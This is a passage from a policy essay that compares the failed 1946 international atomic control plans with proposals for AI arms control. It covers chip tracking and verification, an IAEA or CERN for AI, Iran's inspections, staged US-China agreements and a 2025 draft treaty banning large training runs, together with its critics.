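This is convincing for concepts and options, which people can test on their own merits wherever they came from. But warnings depend more on similarity between the two cases than Hatz allows. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if a modern rival would have the Soviet Union's reasons to refuse, and finding that out requires studying the rival. Nuclear history also can't establish that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, because judging that mostly requires knowledge of AI.

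### Chips and uranium

Later research has revised the 2021 entry most on the subject of verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that verifying nuclear and AI treaties involves much the same tasks, including counting dual-use items across a whole country, checking companies as well as governments, and protecting secrets. According to Hatz, Baker thinks the difficulty of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if checks focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods early enough.

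Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* for focusing on hardware, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Data and algorithms are much harder to control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used and a model's score on standard tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium. Both depend on an input that is hard to produce, and the sites can be enormous, like Amazon's 960-megawatt nuclear-powered data centre campus.

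Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, set out three tasks for an inspectorate: following new chips from the factory, watching known data centres, and finding existing chips that somebody had hidden. They consider following new chips feasible because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. They think watching known data centres is feasible too, since inspectors could shut down a site as a last resort.

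Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring AI. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for detecting data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has looked only for large buildings and has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing. Yet a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which they review, would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

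They admit that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This omission is serious because the negotiators of 1946 spent much of their effort on that kind of problem.

Chips would differ from uranium even if they could be tracked perfectly. They are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Kamel (2024) points out in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that nuclear inspectors work with fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium-235, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

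The comparison fails most clearly for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, confiscating the chips used for training does not get the model back. Enriched uranium cannot be copied, and someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the material. Stolen weights are much closer to the finished product. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards with further training, as Klyman and Piliero note. Controlling chips can therefore restrict who first builds a dangerous model, but it does much less to restrict who has one afterwards.

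Groves was overconfident about his control of the world's uranium, and a government that relied on today's bottlenecks in the chip supply could make the same mistake. Sastry and colleagues observe that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't need American parts.

Researchers are also developing ways to check what known chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting raw evidence from the data going in and out of a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Other checks would use that evidence to test whether the owner had told the truth and kept the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds such controls feasible in principle, though most are concepts or early designs and only a few are ready to use. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot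 studies and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

These methods measure computing, which is only indirect evidence of danger. Experts can check a satellite photograph of a missile site against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent way to detect in advance what harm an AI system might do. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Zaidi and Dafoe were therefore probably too pessimistic about verification at large data centres and right about nearly every other aspect of verification.

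### The 2021 list in 2026

The entry on secrecy is now the most outdated. Leading laboratories hold back their strongest models, while anyone can download others that are somewhat less capable. This is fairly close to how Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 1940s, when the basic science was widely known and governments guarded the rest. Companies now do most of the guarding, so an official may have to rely on a company's account of what an unreleased model can do, much as Truman relied on Groves. The secrecy may not last. Hatz cites Toby Ord's conclusion, from his study of the Manhattan Project, that the key ideas would leak to rival teams even under security as tight as at Los Alamos.

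Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them, so the subject sounds less far-fetched than it did in 2021. But the risks may still be hard to see, because people can be worried without having the same danger in mind or clearly understanding how it would come about. Dumbacher argues that leaders feel less urgency about intangible harms, particularly if controls would require their country to give up an advantage. Alarm also doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. A month after Hiroshima, most Americans still wanted to keep the secret of the bomb.

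The claim that relations between today's great powers are less zero-sum also needs qualifying. The United States and China trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did, and they have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, though ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats that as only a starting point. But American export controls on chips have aimed to keep China behind, which is a zero-sum goal. Military rivalry is also growing. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China probably still have more to gain from each other than the superpowers did in 1946, but less so in AI than in most areas. The negotiators of 1946 also had the advantage that their countries had just won a war as allies.

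## Does Zaidi's history support an IAEA or a CERN for AI?

The history gives more reason to doubt an IAEA for AI than to support one, at least if the agency would only carry out inspections. It provides little evidence for or against a shared laboratory like CERN. The plans of 1946 most closely resemble a more drastic modern idea, in which an international body would own and run all the dangerous work.

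These designs are easy to confuse because people use "CERN for AI" in two ways. Some mean a laboratory like the real CERN, which does research alongside national laboratories and restricts nobody. Others mean the version described in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), in which one secure international laboratory would work on the most advanced AI and everyone else would have to stop. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, called this the "Island" model, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, backed something similar under the name of CERN. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) also lists a CERN for AI as an "International Monopoly", next to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Despite the name, such a laboratory would be an Atomic Development Authority for AI.

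| Design | Nuclear model | What states could still do themselves | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of national projects | IAEA | Build advanced AI within agreed rules | OpenAI's proposal of 2023; the agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which would monitor national regulation |
| Joint research beside national projects | CERN | Anything | A CERN for AI in the literal sense |
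| International ownership of dangerous work | Atomic Development Authority | Only work judged safe | Hogarth's Island; the International Monopoly of Emery-Xu and colleagues |

A literal CERN for AI would leave every national project running, so it could not stop an arms race by itself. It might also help rivals catch up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge. Limiting the laboratory to safety research would only partly solve this problem. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as summarised by Hatz, found that cooperating on complex safety technology required a lot of trust because useful help could expose secrets.

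### What inspectors can do

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants rejected an inspectorate because they saw "no prospect of security" in a system that left dangerous plants with states and relied on inspectors to police them. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the objection was only partly technical. Rival governments would have strong reasons to cheat, and inspectors would have to separate permitted from forbidden uses of the same science, which would cause endless disputes. International ownership would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

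This reasoning applies at least as well to AI, since the same data centre can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors would still be useful. The consultants also wanted them to check the civilian plants that states would keep.

Governments later settled for an inspectorate, and Signore Galilei concludes that a partial, targeted agency may be far more feasible than a monopoly. That is probably right, but the IAEA became feasible by leaving out the hardest part, power over the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China. It checks that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) quotes an official history that calls the agency "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years.

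An IAEA for AI would have to restrain the leading powers themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They point out that the governments that banned biological weapons in the 1970s could rely on nuclear weapons instead, and that the ban included no means of verification. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, but both countries kept plenty of other missiles.

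Iran is the best test of what inspectors can achieve against a determined government. In Wasil's account, whistleblowers exposed its secret programme in the early 2000s, and IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to a deal that limited its programme and allowed extensive inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began expanding its programme the next year and reduced its cooperation with inspectors, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*.

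In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant for the first time in two decades, and Israeli and American strikes began a day later. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) reports that the agency then suspended inspections and relied on satellite images, while Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. More strikes followed between February and April 2026. In June, American and Iranian officials were still contradicting each other about whether inspectors would return, according to FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026).

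The inspectors did provide facts that most governments accepted, and a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme for a few years. But inspectors find it harder to determine a country's intentions than to measure its uranium. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He adds that an IAEA for AI would not, on its own, tell governments how to respond to a country that refuses to follow the rules.

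Wasil found the same weakness in the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, which can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but tougher measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia was supporting Syria. An AI inspectorate that reported to the Council would have a worse problem, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions. Abolishing the veto would probably not help much, just as it would not have in 1946.

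### Why the 1946 plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise strategic obstacles most, and think these produced much of the confusion and half-hearted support around the talks. One obstacle was the order of the stages, because neither side would give up everything at once and any sequence favoured somebody. In December 1945 the State Department loosened the scheme so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Baruch's plan instead started with the survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

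Another was the transparency-security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, sets out the theory, and Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to 1946. Inspectors have to see enough to show that a country has no secret weapons programme, but the more they see, the more they expose that country to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other. In 1946 there was probably no such level, because the Americans wanted to know what the Soviets were building and where, and a bomber crew would need the same information.

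Iran's inspected nuclear sites were bombed, and a government deciding whether to let foreigners into its data centres will notice that. Inspection may have made no difference to the choice of targets, because Iran's main enrichment plants were publicly known, but the bombing will not have made governments more willing to accept inspection.

Support in Washington was weak for reasons beyond Baruch. The army had shrunk, and officials thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe. Many also thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage, and they worried little about an arms race because they expected to win it. A popular wartime joke mocked the Russians as unable to make even a suitcase in which to deliver an atomic bomb.

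Stalin probably would not have agreed anyway. Historians believe that he was committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones, so his testimony does not show that only one side was to blame. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were also destroying what trust remained.

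The hope placed in "denatured" fuel could have made the scheme fail even after it was signed, though it did not cause the refusal. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope of the same element, which was meant to spoil the fuel as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes of one element, so a state would need a large industrial effort to undo the mixture. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report admitted that this was possible and that the line between safe and dangerous would need "constant reconsideration".

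Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing technically impossible, which is fair for plutonium but too strong for uranium. Most power reactors now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. But a state with enrichment plants can concentrate it further, which is why Iran's plants cause international concern. An international owner of dangerous AI work would face the same difficulty. It would have to decide which models were safe to leave with everyone else, even though users can remove a model's safeguards.

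Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They give five changes that might have, and call them distant:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries' interests clash less in Europe and Asia.
- They have equal conventional and nuclear power, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
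- Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race much more.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

### Would fairer terms have worked?

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose report Hatz summarises, stress that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. This sounds more hopeful than Zaidi and Dafoe's account, because negotiators can change the terms of an offer but have little influence over a leader like Stalin.

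The evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe, though not conclusively. If Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms, a fairer plan would have removed one cause of failure but left others, each enough to make the plan fail. Nobody tested this, because the United States never formally offered the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which was somewhat fairer than Baruch's.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also shows that a treaty with unequal terms can succeed. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them, and nearly every state eventually joined. Many of those states had no realistic hope of matching the superpowers, and in return they got help with nuclear energy or protection from an ally. The Soviet Union could expect in 1946 to catch up, and it did. China looks much more like the Soviet Union here than like a typical member of the treaty.

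Boudreaux and colleagues also think fairness is not enough. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the superpowers could agree on the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. This is close to Zaidi and Dafoe's point about equal power, so the two accounts disagree less about AI than they first seem to.

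### The 1946 idea revived

Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly deserves another look, although they consider it too soon to say whether it would be more feasible than an inspectorate or a club of AI powers. Like proponents of international atomic control in 1946, they argue that a monopoly would make inspection less intrusive. If one body controlled the advanced chips, inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had enough of them, not what each country was training.

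They take seriously the danger that one country might capture the body. They suggest a system of digital keys, so that no large training run could start until every major power had agreed. They also suggest putting the computers somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them. They rely on scale to deter outsiders from starting their own projects, because even other great powers might be unable to catch up if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources.

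This last answer is the weakest, because American officials were just as confident about the Soviet Union. A large lead also wouldn't address the risks from smaller models. The paper concedes in a footnote that if even modest AI lets people make powerful biological weapons, the monopoly would need some form of global verification after all. The paper also gives little explanation of how governments could reach an agreement. They would need an acute common interest in reducing competition, or the monopoly would have to develop by itself.

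### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI in three stages. Each country first declares its data centres, then admits inspectors, then limits training. Suppose also that the United States has more chips and better models than China, and that outsiders can find its large data centres more easily.

| Stage | What the United States gives away | What China gives away | When leaving pays |
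|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Little that China could not find out | The size and location of its chip stock, including smuggled chips | The United States may leave if China looks weaker than it feared |
| Admit inspectors | What its best clusters are doing, and perhaps some of its methods | The same, but with less worth copying | China may leave with what it has learned; either side may leave with a better list of targets |
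| Limit training | Its lead | Its chance of overtaking | Either side may leave, or cheat, if it has enough hidden chips to train a better model first |

The first stage repeats the mistake that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, saw in the Baruch Plan in 1946. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. In the example, China's cards are American uncertainty about its chips and its progress. China has to disclose its chips before the United States has given up anything important, and an American government could use the list to tighten export controls and then withdraw.

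Putting the limits first would only reverse the problem, because the United States would give up its lead before it could check on China, much as Gromyko wanted it to destroy its bombs within three months.

A better plan would go in small rounds. In each round, each country could declare a fifth of its data centres, open those to inspectors and accept a modest limit. Neither country would have to show everything before getting something in return. The transparency-security trade-off would remain, though, because a government cannot take back what inspectors have already seen.

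Emery-Xu and colleagues say that any such plan must also leave time to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If a hidden site could train a forbidden model in four months and inspectors needed six to find it, cheating would be worthwhile however fair the stages were. If inspectors needed only two months, the other side would have two months to act.

### The 2025 draft treaty and its critics

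In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty to halt work on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². That ceiling is very low; training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

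The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could verify compliance for itself. This is probably wise. *Who watches the watchers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that arms control between two parties has usually brought stronger inspection than treaties with many members. The drawback is that other countries would have less say.

The draft would face the same obstacles as the plans of 1946. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information. Counting chips would be easier than enforcing the ban they also propose on some AI research, which would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers and so expose much more of what a laboratory knows.

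In 1946 the United States could abandon negotiations and still have the world's only atomic bombs, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused AI development alone today, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who built it. If leaders in both countries believed this, leaving the treaty would be much less attractive, because it would free them to build something they feared. Stalin, by contrast, does not appear to have feared the bomb or an arms race. The draft treaty therefore depends on something like Zaidi and Dafoe's fourth counterfactual, in which leaders are far more worried, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

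Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, come to the opposite conclusion. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American law held the United States to it, and cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War treaties. They consider verification almost impossible because one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise instead. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the argument about verification.)

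They are right that policing how people use a model would be very hard. But the draft treaty mainly limits how models are trained, which takes thousands of specialised chips, and their own policy also depends on knowing where those chips go. As evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable, they cite an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. These examples weaken the case for export controls at least as much, because China has no reason to help enforce them.

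Dodge and Hochberg are just as confident about the West's control of key parts of the chip supply as Groves was about his control of the world's uranium. They cite estimates that the West's control will last another five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten.
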